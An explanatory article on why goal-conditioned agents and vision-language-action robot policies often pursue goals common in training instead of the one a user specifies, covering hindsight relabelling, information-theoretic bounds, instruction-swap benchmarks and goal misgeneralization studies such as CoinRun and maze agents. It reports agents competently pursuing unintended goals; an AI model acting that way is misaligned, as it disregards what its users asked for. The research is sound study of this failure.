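# Goal-conditioned agents that drift toward frequent training goals instead of the specified one

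## How agents are trained to pursue a goal they are given

A goal-conditioned agent is a machine-learning system that chooses its actions based on its view of the current situation and a description of the goal it should achieve. The description can be a target position, a picture of the desired result or a sentence in English. One network can do many jobs because the user can change the goal without changing the network. These agents often drift towards whichever goal was common in training, even when the user has asked for a different, achievable one.

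A small experiment with a real robot arm shows the pattern. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) put three identical white cups in front of the arm. They had trained the arm's control model, π0.5, on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. When they asked for the middle cup, the arm went to it in all ten trials and picked it up in nine. When they asked for the left cup, the arm took the middle one in eight of ten trials, and when they asked for the right cup, it took the middle one in seven.

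All fifteen of those wrong pickups succeeded, so clumsiness does not explain them. The middle cup was the arm's default target, the goal that training most often paired with the scene (or, in other settings, most often rewarded overall). Ten trials per instruction give only rough percentages, and one demonstration is not much to learn from. Still, the arm succeeded all three times it reached for the right-hand cup, so it could make the movement, and the errors were in its choice of cup.

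### A policy with a slot for the goal

Researchers call the rule by which an agent picks its actions a policy. An ordinary policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in the state s. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), has one more input, the goal g. *Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2023) credits the setup to work by Kaelbling in 1993. Every goal has its own reward function R_g, and training looks for a single policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

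V(s, g) = E[ Σ γ^t R_g(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s ]

V is the expected total reward when the policy starts in state s with goal g. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some early systems learned a separate value function for each goal. According to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a 2015 design replaced these with one function that takes the goal as an input, and what the agent learned about one goal then helped with others.

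One way to train such a policy is reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) over many sampled goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual arrangement. Each practice run, or episode, begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal. The policy receives the same goal at every step of the episode. The reward is −1 on each step where the goal is unmet and 0 where it is met, with no partial credit.

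An agent that never reaches its goal receives only rewards of −1, which give it nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a toy puzzle in which the agent must turn a row of bits into a particular pattern by flipping one bit at a time. A standard learning algorithm could solve the puzzle only for rows of up to 13 bits.

Their remedy is hindsight relabelling, which means training on a past attempt as if the goal had been whatever the agent in fact reached. In its simplest version it works like this:

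1. Draw a goal g and a starting state, and let the policy act.
2. Store every step of the episode together with g and the reward for g.
3. Take the outcome at the end of the episode, call it g′, and store every step a second time with g′ in place of g and the reward worked out afresh.
4. Update the policy on a random sample of stored steps, then go back to the start.

A hockey shot that misses the net on the right would have been a good shot at a net further to the right, and relabelling turns the miss into training data by substituting that goal for the original. The substitution is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the world responds to them. It requires an "off-policy" algorithm, one that can learn from actions that another policy chose. With relabelling, the same learner solved the puzzle with up to 50 bits. The team also trained a simulated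 arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and move it, with g as the desired position of the object, and the trained policies also worked on a physical robot. In these tasks the object and its target started in random places, so the policy could infer little about the goal from the scene and had to use g.

The other way to train an agent is imitation, which needs no reward. Human operators steer the robot through a task by remote control, and each recording is paired with an instruction that states the task. Behavioural cloning then trains the policy π to output the operator's movements when given the same observations and instruction. For each recorded step, it minimizes a loss L(π(o_≤t; T), a_t), where o_≤t is everything the robot has observed so far, T is the task, and a_t is what the operator did next. A policy that gets its goal as an instruction in words is called language-conditioned.

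Both methods score only the agent's actions, without checking whether it used g to choose them. A policy that ignored g completely would still be a valid solution, and it would score well wherever the state alone is enough to identify the goal.

### Robots that take instructions in words

Much of the evidence on default targets comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs). *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes a VLA as a pretrained vision-language model that is trained further to output robot actions. A vision-language model is a network that has learned from images and text on the web to do things like answer questions about a picture. Researchers hope its knowledge of objects and words will carry over to physical control.

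*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "vision-language-action model" for a network that outputs a robot's movements as text. The network receives a camera image and a question about what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction. It answers with a string of whole numbers that cover the change in the gripper's position, its rotation, how far it opens, and whether the episode is over. Each continuous quantity takes one of 256 levels. The demonstrations came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen, and each demonstration was labeled with an instruction made of a verb and one or more nouns, such as "pick" and "7up can". Brohan and colleagues found that training on these demonstrations together with the web data the network was first trained on led to better generalization than training on robot data alone.

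Newer VLAs usually predict a chunk of future movements at once. Kadam and Parsa write the inputs as the camera images I, the instruction ℓ and the robot's joint readings q. The instruction corresponds to g, and the images and joint readings together correspond to s. Many recent models, including π0.5, also have a separate "action expert" that starts from random noise and refines it in several passes into a smooth chunk of movement. In these models, the instruction has to get from the language side of the network to the action side before it can affect where the arm goes.

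The standard benchmark is LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) originally built it to study whether a robot can learn one task after another and carry knowledge across without forgetting. They supplied 50 demonstrations by human operators for each task. Kadam and Parsa now list LIBERO as the most widely reported benchmark for vision-language-action (VLA) models. VLA researchers typically use four suites of ten tasks each, training a model on the demonstrations and then testing it on the same tasks.

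| Suite | What the robot has to do | What differs between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Put one of two identical bowls on a plate | Where the correct bowl stands |
| Object | Pick up one particular object and put it in a basket | Which object it is |
| Goal | Carry out various tasks with the same objects in the same places | Only the goal |
| Long | Carry out longer tasks with several steps | Objects, layouts and goals together |

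The usual score is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task. *NF-VLA* (2026) uses a typical protocol of 50 episodes per task and 2,000 in total, and its model completed 1,967 of them (98.35%). *GeoMem-VLA* (2026) reports between 99.6% and 99.8% on Spatial, Object and Goal. LIBERO is therefore close to solved as a test of manipulation skill within familiar scenes.

LIBERO is a much weaker test of whether a robot does what the user asks. The Goal suite tests this to some extent, because its ten tasks share one scene and the robot needs the instruction to tell which one the user wants. In the other suites, the robot can often infer the task from the layout or the set of objects. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Not in Control* that, in general, successful execution cannot establish whether a policy followed the instruction or inferred the task from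 the scene. Several later studies therefore use an instruction swap, which keeps a LIBERO scene fixed and changes the instruction to another feasible goal.

### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

Agents can learn an unintended goal even when they receive no goal as input. The best-known example is from the video game CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then tested them on levels where it was placed randomly. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

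Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations after training in which that goal and the intended one agreed. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward, so reward alone could not favour either goal. The researchers name two conditions necessary for this failure, though neither guarantees it. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy for the intended goal must correlate with it during training but diverge from it later.

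The coin still had some influence on the CoinRun agents. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, given that it would sometimes bump into it by chance, and the real agents missed it less often. "The agent wants to go right" is therefore a decent summary of the behaviour, but it slightly oversimplifies.

An agent that falls into a pit or runs on the spot has lost its skills and shows no sign of pursuing a new goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralization with a formal test that compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. Under the first, the system is an agent that maximizes some reward function, and the path has probability p_agt(τ). Under the second, it is a device that follows a fixed rule, and the path has probability p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward in the new setting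 is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a single agent to illustrate the same contrast between failing at a task and competently pursuing the wrong goal. In training, the agent was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and following an expert partner that already knew the order always earned reward. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward.

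Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more broadly than Langosco and colleagues do, applying it outside reinforcement learning as well. Their definition adds a requirement that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would be enough for it to achieve that goal. The behaviour must also fit some other goal, but the model need not contain an inner representation of that goal or any "desire" to pursue it. The definition concerns only what a system does, so an arm that keeps taking the middle cup can qualify whatever the mechanism.

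### What a goal input adds

Reward shaped the CoinRun agent's network during training, but nothing in the agent's input identified the coin as its goal, and at test time it had only the image on the screen. Given its training, running to the right was a reasonable interpretation of the task. The agent among the spheres had slightly more information. It could observe its own past reward, so it might have detected that following no longer brought reward.

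The user tells a goal-conditioned agent its goal explicitly, and the goal stays in the agent's input for the whole attempt. Ambiguity about what training was for should therefore matter less than it does for an agent that has to infer its goal from training. If a goal-conditioned agent still pursues its default target, we also need to explain what happened to the specified goal after the agent received it.

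An agent may not be using the goal it is given. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket. When its instruction was replaced with a string of random letters, it made almost exactly the same movements as before. This shows that the policy didn't need the instruction in this scene, but it can hardly be called disobedience, since the random letters didn't specify a different goal.

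An agent may instead respond to the goal but misinterpret it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found vision-language-action models (VLAs) that redirected the robot's arm when given a new instruction, but to where the requested object had been in training rather than to its current location.

Alternatively, the network may encode the goal correctly, but a stronger influence may override it. Jiang and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a piece of information can be read from a network's internal activity. The probes accurately recovered the requested object from policies that mostly reached for the usual one. The arm goes to the usual object whether the goal was never encoded or was encoded and then overridden, so telling the two cases apart requires measurements inside the network.

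An arm that takes the middle cup when the user asked for the left one could be any of three kinds of agent. It may follow instructions imperfectly, in which case its behaviour would match the user's words across most scenes and obstacles. It may have a habit, a practised movement that a familiar scene triggers and that would fail if the scene's cues changed. Or it may have a fixed objective that it would pursue by whatever means were available, regardless of instructions.

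## Why uneven training data weakens the goal input

To collect robot demonstrations, an operator usually sets up a scene, performs the same task in it many times, then moves on to a new scene and task. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the instruction predictable from the scene. If a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always to open it. A policy trained on such data can work out what to do from the image, so the words add very little.

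The argument has a precise mathematical form, which supports a weaker conclusion than the one people tend to draw from it.

### How the scene and the instruction combine

A dataset might contain 100 demonstrations recorded at a table with a cup and a bowl on it. The instruction names the cup in 95 of them and the bowl in the other five. In every demonstration, the operator picks up the named object.

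Lian and colleagues use Bayes' rule to split a policy into parts:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(ℓ | a, v) · p(a | v) / p(ℓ | v)

Here v is what the robot sees, ℓ is the instruction and a is the action.

- p(a | v) is the vision-only prior, the distribution of actions a policy would choose from the scene alone. On this table it is 95% cup and 5% bowl.
- p(ℓ | a, v) is the probability that this instruction accompanies this action in this scene. For the word "bowl" it is 1 if the action is a reach for the bowl and 0 if it is a reach for the cup.
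- p(ℓ | v) is how well the scene alone predicts the instruction: 0.95 for "cup" and 0.05 for "bowl".

The ratio p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v) is the instruction's correction to the prior. It is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for "cup" and 1/0.05, or 20, for "bowl". A policy that never learned to make this correction would therefore be nearly right about the cup but badly wrong about the bowl.

Lian and colleagues conclude that when the scene almost determines the instruction, the correction shrinks towards 1 and the policy collapses into the vision-only prior. This is true for the usual instruction, but for the rare one the same formula requires a very large correction, which the network has to learn from only five demonstrations.

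Suppose the network learns the correction imperfectly and treats the word "bowl" as ten times more likely to accompany a reach for the bowl than a reach for the cup. The scene favours the cup by 19:1, so the combined odds are 19:10 for the cup. A network that picks in proportion to those odds takes the bowl only about 34% of the time, and one that always picks the more likely option never takes it.

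This network does respond to the instruction, since the word raised the bowl's chances from 5% to 34%. In a scene where cup and bowl were equally common in training, the same evidence from the word would make the network choose the bowl 91% of the time. To reach 90% on the lopsided table, the network would need evidence favoring the bowl by 171:1. Real networks may not combine evidence this neatly, but the example shows how a policy can interpret a word fairly well and still mostly go for its default target.

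### What ignoring the instruction costs in training

Would training push the network to learn the missing correction? That depends on how much it loses by not learning it, and there is an upper limit on the loss:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the scene, and H(ℓ | a, v) is what remains after also seeing the action. The difference, I(ℓ; a | v), is the information that the instruction and action share beyond what the scene reveals. Entropy can't be negative, so I(ℓ; a | v) can't exceed H(ℓ | v). If the scene fully determines the instruction, both are zero, and the instruction adds no information about the action.

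Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, connect this bound to the training loss. They consider a policy that learns by minimizing the average of −log π(a | v, ℓ), a penalty that grows as the policy gives less probability to what the operator did. The lowest loss a policy can reach with the instruction is H(a | v, ℓ). The lowest it can reach from the image alone is H(a | v). The gap between them is exactly I(ℓ; a | v), so if H(ℓ | v) is at most some small number ε, then

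L_with instruction ≤ L_vision only ≤ L_with instruction + ε

On the table with the cup and the bowl, the best policy that ignores instructions gives the cup a probability of 0.95 and the bowl 0.05. Its loss is −log₂ 0.95, or 0.074 bits, on each cup demonstration and −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits, on each bowl demonstration, for an average of 0.286 bits. A policy that used the instruction perfectly would have zero loss. If the demonstrations were split 50:50, ignoring the instruction would raise the average loss to a full bit.

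So the incentive to use the words is a bit more than a quarter of what it would be with balanced data, and about three quarters of that incentive comes from the five bowl demonstrations. At a 99:1 split, the incentive drops to 0.08 bits. For the robot with three white cups, whose demonstrations split 20:1:1, the penalty for ignoring instructions was 0.53 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if the cups had been equally common. The arm still usually took the middle cup despite this penalty.

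These sums are exact only for the loss that Xu and colleagues analyse. Many newer VLAs use a different loss, so for them the figures in bits are only a rough guide to the size of the incentive.

### Common overall and common in a scene

The quantity in the bound is H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty within a scene. How often a goal occurs in the whole dataset is a separate matter, and the two can come apart completely. Imagine 100 demonstrations split between a kitchen and an office, with a cup and a bowl on the table in both rooms:

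| Demonstrations | Cup : bowl overall | Average cost of ignoring the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: 50 cup. Office: 50 bowl | 50:50 | 0 bits |
| 25 cup and 25 bowl in each room | 50:50 | 1 bit |
| 95% cup and 5% bowl in each room | 95:5 | 0.286 bits |
| Kitchen: 90 cup. Office: 5 cup and 5 bowl | 95:5 | 0.1 bits (0 in the kitchen, 1 in the office) |

Although the first dataset is perfectly balanced by count, the network can fit it without using its instructions. The last dataset is heavily skewed by count, but the network has to use the instruction every time it works in the office.

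The LIBERO benchmark contains a real case of the first kind. Every task in its Object suite has the same number of demonstrations, so no object is more common than any other. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a single random frame of a demonstration. The remaining uncertainty about the instruction was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, effectively zero. On their own pick-and-place dataset, with 75 different instructions and four randomly chosen objects in each scene, the uncertainty was 0.072.

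Even 0.072 is surprisingly low, since four equally likely targets should leave two bits of uncertainty when an attempt starts. This is probably partly because a frame from the middle of a demonstration often shows the gripper at or near the object, which reveals the instruction. An average over whole demonstrations therefore understates how much the instruction matters in the first moments, when the arm commits to a target.

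The definition of "the same scene" is also somewhat vague. Two camera images are almost never identical, so a large enough network could memorize the instruction for every training image, even in a dataset full of ambiguous scenes. This would not help it on new images. The practical question is whether the instruction can be predicted from features that carry over to the scenes where the robot will work, such as which objects are present or the camera's position.

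### Policies trained with no instructions at all

Lian and colleagues tested how much instructions contribute to success on standard benchmarks. They built a vision-language-action model on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, trained it on images alone, and compared its success rate with that of the same model trained with instructions as well. One of the benchmarks was RoboCasa, which consists of simulated kitchen tasks, and they used 24 of these with a humanoid robot.

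| Benchmark | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Without instructions, the model did slightly better on LIBERO Object, but its success rate fell to 9.8% on LIBERO Goal, where ten different tasks share one scene. A robot that picked one of the ten tasks at random and did it well would score about the same.

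Instructions raised the model's average success rate on RoboCasa by three points, but their effect varied widely by task. The model put a bottle in a cabinet and closed it in 70% of trials without instructions, compared with 46% with them. It moved an object from a plate to a bowl in only 26% of trials without instructions, compared with 60% with them. Each rate comes from 50 trials, so some of the variation is noise, but clearly not all of it.

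These pilots show that a robot can pass most of these tests without instructions, but not that a model trained with instructions ignores them. The LIBERO Goal result suggests that a single model trained on all four suites together did use the instructions in that suite, where it needed them.

In a third pilot, Lian and colleagues trained models with and without instructions on two large collections of real-robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The model without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model with them. The researchers call these losses comparable, though the first is over 60% higher. When they tested the models in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the training recordings, the model without instructions almost never succeeded. They treat this as their key evidence for a visual shortcut. The result shows that what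 a model learns from images alone can fail badly in new surroundings. But the model trained with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials there, so it can't have been relying on the same shortcut to the same extent.

### Does a redundant instruction have to be ignored?

Both groups of researchers draw strong conclusions that do not follow from the bound. Xu and colleagues write that the shortcut turns the trained model into a vision-only policy, and Lian and colleagues write that a vanishing H(ℓ | v) prevents the model from learning to depend on the instruction.

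If a dataset has only cups in the kitchen and only bowls in the office, a robot that follows instructions and a robot that ignores them and goes by the room would both fit the data perfectly. On the training data, I(ℓ; a | v) is zero for both because it is computed only over combinations of scene and instruction that occur there. The robots would act differently only on requests missing from training, such as a request for a bowl in the kitchen. The bound means that training gives no incentive to learn to follow instructions, but it doesn't determine which robot training will produce.

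Some other factor must lead the policy to ignore the instruction. *APT* (2026) suggests that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of the network to reduce its loss) should favour a policy that ignores the instruction because it is simpler, at least when the action expert starts from random values. This argument about how networks learn is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the information bound.

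In the best test, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026, *When Listening Becomes Easier*) trained several VLAs on the same data. They paired each of two tasks with its own visual cue, so the cue and the instruction always agreed in training. Then they gave the robot the instruction for one task with the cue for the other. They measured how often it attempted the task that matched the cue (which they call the shortcut rate) and how often it completed the instructed task.

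In one experiment, the cue was the camera angle in two LIBERO Spatial tasks. In another, run in a different simulator, a two-armed robot put a cube on a mat to the left or right, and the cue was the background colour. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model (VLA), and two of the rows below are for variants of it.

| Policy | Camera angle: shortcut / obeyed | Background: shortcut / obeyed |
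|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% / 10% | 0% / 5% |
| SmolVLA with an untrained action expert | 17% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 45% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| π0 | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| π0.5 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The data was the same within each column, so data alone can't explain the shortcuts. Results also varied between training runs of the same design. The 17% is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

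SmolVLA's zeros show that it avoided the shortcut, but it still didn't follow instructions reliably. When the cue and the instruction conflicted, it usually completed neither task, although it succeeded on the cube task 98% of the time when they agreed.

The policies in the first two rows differ in whether the action expert had earlier training on robot data. Starting it from random values raised the shortcut rate in the cube task from 0% to 100%, which fits *APT*'s argument that an untrained action expert drifts towards the vision-only solution. But π0 and π0.5 also had earlier robot training and took the shortcut almost every time, so a trained action expert is not enough to prevent the shortcut.

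Gerigk and colleagues found cleaner evidence with a real two-armed robot, which they trained to put a cup on a left or right target, using 100 demonstrations of each. The purple cup always went left and the green cup always went right, so the colour determined the instruction and H(ℓ | v) was zero. In 40 trials where the instruction conflicted with the colour, the SmolVLA model followed the instruction 31 times and never attempted the task that matched the colour, so a network can evidently learn to use words that it never needed in training.

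The researchers then added a second cue, a blue towel in the background of the purple-cup demonstrations. This could not reduce H(ℓ | v), which was already zero, but SmolVLA's shortcut rate still rose from 0% to 27.5%, and the rate for the variant with the older vision-language model rose from 17.5% to 100%. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so the exact figures may not replicate, but the jump to 40 shortcuts in 40 trials is hard to attribute to chance. The shortcut rate seems to depend on how easily a network can pick up the cue, as well as on how well the cue predicts the instruction.

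Models sometimes follow the instruction and ignore the image instead, as did the VLAs that Zhang and colleagues saw reaching for an object's old location. Either pattern can arise when two inputs carry the same information.

### Whether hindsight relabelling adds a skew of its own

Training goals can also become uneven in reinforcement learning, which doesn't depend on what human operators chose to demonstrate. Hindsight relabelling takes its substitute goals from the outcomes an agent reached, and an agent reaches some outcomes much more often than others.

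*GCHR* (2025) defines the goals available for relabelling a step as those the agent achieved from that step to the end of the attempt, so every relabelled attempt is a success by construction. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) writes the distribution of relabelled data as ρ(s, a) · p⁺(s⁺ | s, a), where the first factor is how often the policy visits a state and takes an action there, and the second is how likely each future state s⁺ is to follow. The distribution of relabelled goals therefore reflects how the policy already behaves.

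Suppose a robot practises pushing a box to ten target positions, equally often, and early in training the box barely moves in 80 of 100 attempts. The simplest version of relabelling stores each attempt twice, once with its original goal and once with the box's final position as the goal. Of the 200 stored attempts, 80 now have a goal close to where the box started, while each target is the original goal of only ten. Leaving the box roughly where it started therefore makes up 40% of the training goals, although it was never an assigned target.

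*Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (2019) describes a version of this problem. Relabelling assumes that the agent's actions produced the outcome. If the robot never touches the ball, the "achieved" goal is just the ball's starting position, and the attempt becomes a misleading example of success. The paper proposes filtering out such examples.

The skew may fade, though. The original goals, which are the ones people care about, stay in the data. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe the replayed goals as shifting from ones that a random agent could reach to harder ones, and *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes them as moving closer to the desired goals as training goes on. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists uniform random sampling and sampling from a generative model as other ways to choose substitute goals,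 but notes that hindsight relabelling remains the most common.

A skew in how often goals occur overall doesn't by itself make the goal input redundant. Early in an attempt, the same state can lead to many different outcomes, and the relabelled goal identifies which one followed, so the agent still has to use the goal to choose its action. The input becomes redundant only where the state already narrows down the outcome, for example after a puck has slid out of the robot's reach and the agent's actions can no longer affect where it stops.

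Relabelling could cause drift towards default targets through a clear mechanism, but none of these results shows an agent going to an over-represented goal after receiving a different one. Testing for this would require training agents with different amounts of relabelling, then comparing their errors on rare goals with how often each goal appeared in the stored data.

### How much contrary data it takes

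If one-sided training creates a default target, adding cases that contradict that target should weaken it. The most careful measurements of this effect come from video-game and maze agents, which have a clear default target but no goal input.

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. When that share was just 2%, the agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run on to the end, and higher shares reduced this failure further. The researchers usually trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% would be about 2,000 levels in which running to the right was not enough to get the coin.

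The behaviour was more persistent in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Originally, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. The researchers then let it appear anywhere within a region around that corner, and widened the region step by step. Agents trained with wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Counterexamples seem to help less when they differ only slightly from the usual case.

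Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal if too few training levels penalize that goal. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing a stand-in goal there, such as going to the corner, can reduce the agent's reward under the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the stand-in can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. Training only finds a policy within some margin ε of the best, so if α ≤ ε, an agent with the wrong goal can count as fully trained.

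Like the information bound, this shows that misgeneralization is possible. The researchers say they are not modelling which policy a network will prefer. To find out what happens in practice, they trained agents in three kinds of maze, with α at 0%, at values from 0.001% to 10%, and at 100%. They tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

| Maze | True goal | Stand-in goal | Share needed to prevent misgeneralization |
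|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below those shares, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced agents that did well on familiar levels but skilfully pursued the stand-in goal on levels that distinguished it from the intended one. Two of the three thresholds are well above the 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun, so no single share is safe in all cases.

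Abdel Sadek and colleagues also examined what moves the threshold. In the dish maze, the agent's input marks each object's position on its own grid, and the researchers deliberately included six copies of the dish grid but only one of the cheese grid. With one copy of each, agents were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. The extra dish copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that misgeneralize. Gerigk and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added the blue towel, as agents followed a more prominent cue more often even though it was no better a predictor.

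Longer training helped a little. In the dish maze with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. The theorem would predict this if more training shrinks ε. With a smaller share of distinguishing levels, extra training helped less, and even 1.5 billion steps did not make up for the missing examples.

Showing the agent the rare levels more often did work. The researchers tried methods that track regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent gets, and replay the levels where it is largest. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods replay those levels often. In the corner maze, all of them prevented misgeneralization at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed. The most powerful method, which could also edit levels and was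 given the best possible reward for each, worked at every α above zero in all three mazes. When it had to estimate that reward in the keys-and-chests maze, it did worse than ordinary training because it replayed the wrong levels.

These percentages don't carry over directly to robots that take instructions. The maze agents had to infer the goal from reward, and they practised for hundreds of millions of steps, so even a 1% share gave them many contrary examples. In the three-cup experiment, 9% of the demonstrations contradicted the default. That share would have been nearly enough or more than enough in each of the three mazes, but here it amounted to only two of the 22 demonstrations, one for each outer cup.

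## What robots do when the instruction names a less usual target

The three-cup test is an instruction swap. If the arm goes to the same target after the user asks for a different one, the instruction did not determine the target.

Ordinary success rates can't show whether a robot is following the instruction or drifting toward a frequent training goal, because standard tests only use the instruction that belongs to each scene. *LIBERO-PRO* points out that the standard LIBERO tests repeat the training tasks with only tiny changes to where objects start. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) found that in six of the Object suite's ten tasks, the target never moves across the 50 standard starting states.

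Success rates are also hard to interpret after a swap. A robot that fails to deliver the milk may have reached for the milk and dropped it, or it may have delivered the ketchup instead. Only the second failure is drift towards the default target, so a swap experiment needs to record which object the robot reached for as well as whether it finished the task.

### The requested object or the usual one

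Fang and colleagues built a set of swaps called LIBERO-CF, which gives LIBERO scenes new instructions that the robot could physically carry out. It has four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only background in the scene's original task.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) asks for longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that the policy never saw during fine-tuning, the final round of training on LIBERO itself.

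The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the requested object, whether or not the robot completes the task. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. Fang and colleagues calculated both rates for the instructed task and for the scene's original training task. They ran 50 trials per task, and the table averages the results across the four suites. The two grounding rates can add up to more than 100% because a gripper can touch both objects in one trial.

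| Model | Touched requested object | Touched training object | Completed instructed task | Completed training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in nearly four out of five trials, although nobody had asked for it.

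Some results are large exceptions to the averages. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials and the training object in 37.1%. On CF-Long, X-VLA completed the instructed task in 47.6% of trials and the training task in 9.1%. But neither model followed instructions well in general. On CF-Object, π0 touched the requested object in 6.0% of trials, and X-VLA never completed an instructed task.

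Jiang and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the test. Each LIBERO-Object scene contains six objects, and the instruction always has the form "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". They changed only the name of the object to pick up. Every alternative was visible, within reach and present in the training set. They recorded which object the robot made a committed move towards. Two of their four policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are "world-action models", which learn to predict future video as well as actions.

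| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

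Learning to predict video evidently did not solve the problem. In the simulated results, each scene had its own default target. A general preference for some popular object can't explain this, because the Object suite has the same number of demonstrations for every task.

The rates depend heavily on which swaps the researchers choose. π0.5 completed the instructed task in 5.8% of trials on CF-Object and in 11.5% of Jiang and colleagues' simulated trials. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) tested 22 swaps on the same LIBERO suite, and π0.5 completed 37.7% of those trials. Across all the paper's swaps that changed the object, its success on individual tasks ranged from 0% to 80%. All three averages are far below the 98% or more that π0.5 scores on the suite's original instructions.

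### Did the robots understand the request?

These robots may not have understood the new instructions. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the training object from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same new instructions. Removing that object should not help a policy much if it does not know the requested object's name.

| Model | Touched requested object, usual object present | Touched requested object, usual object removed |
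|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% |
| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% |

The average success rate also rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. This suggests that in many of the original failures, the policy could find the requested object but chose its usual target when that was available.

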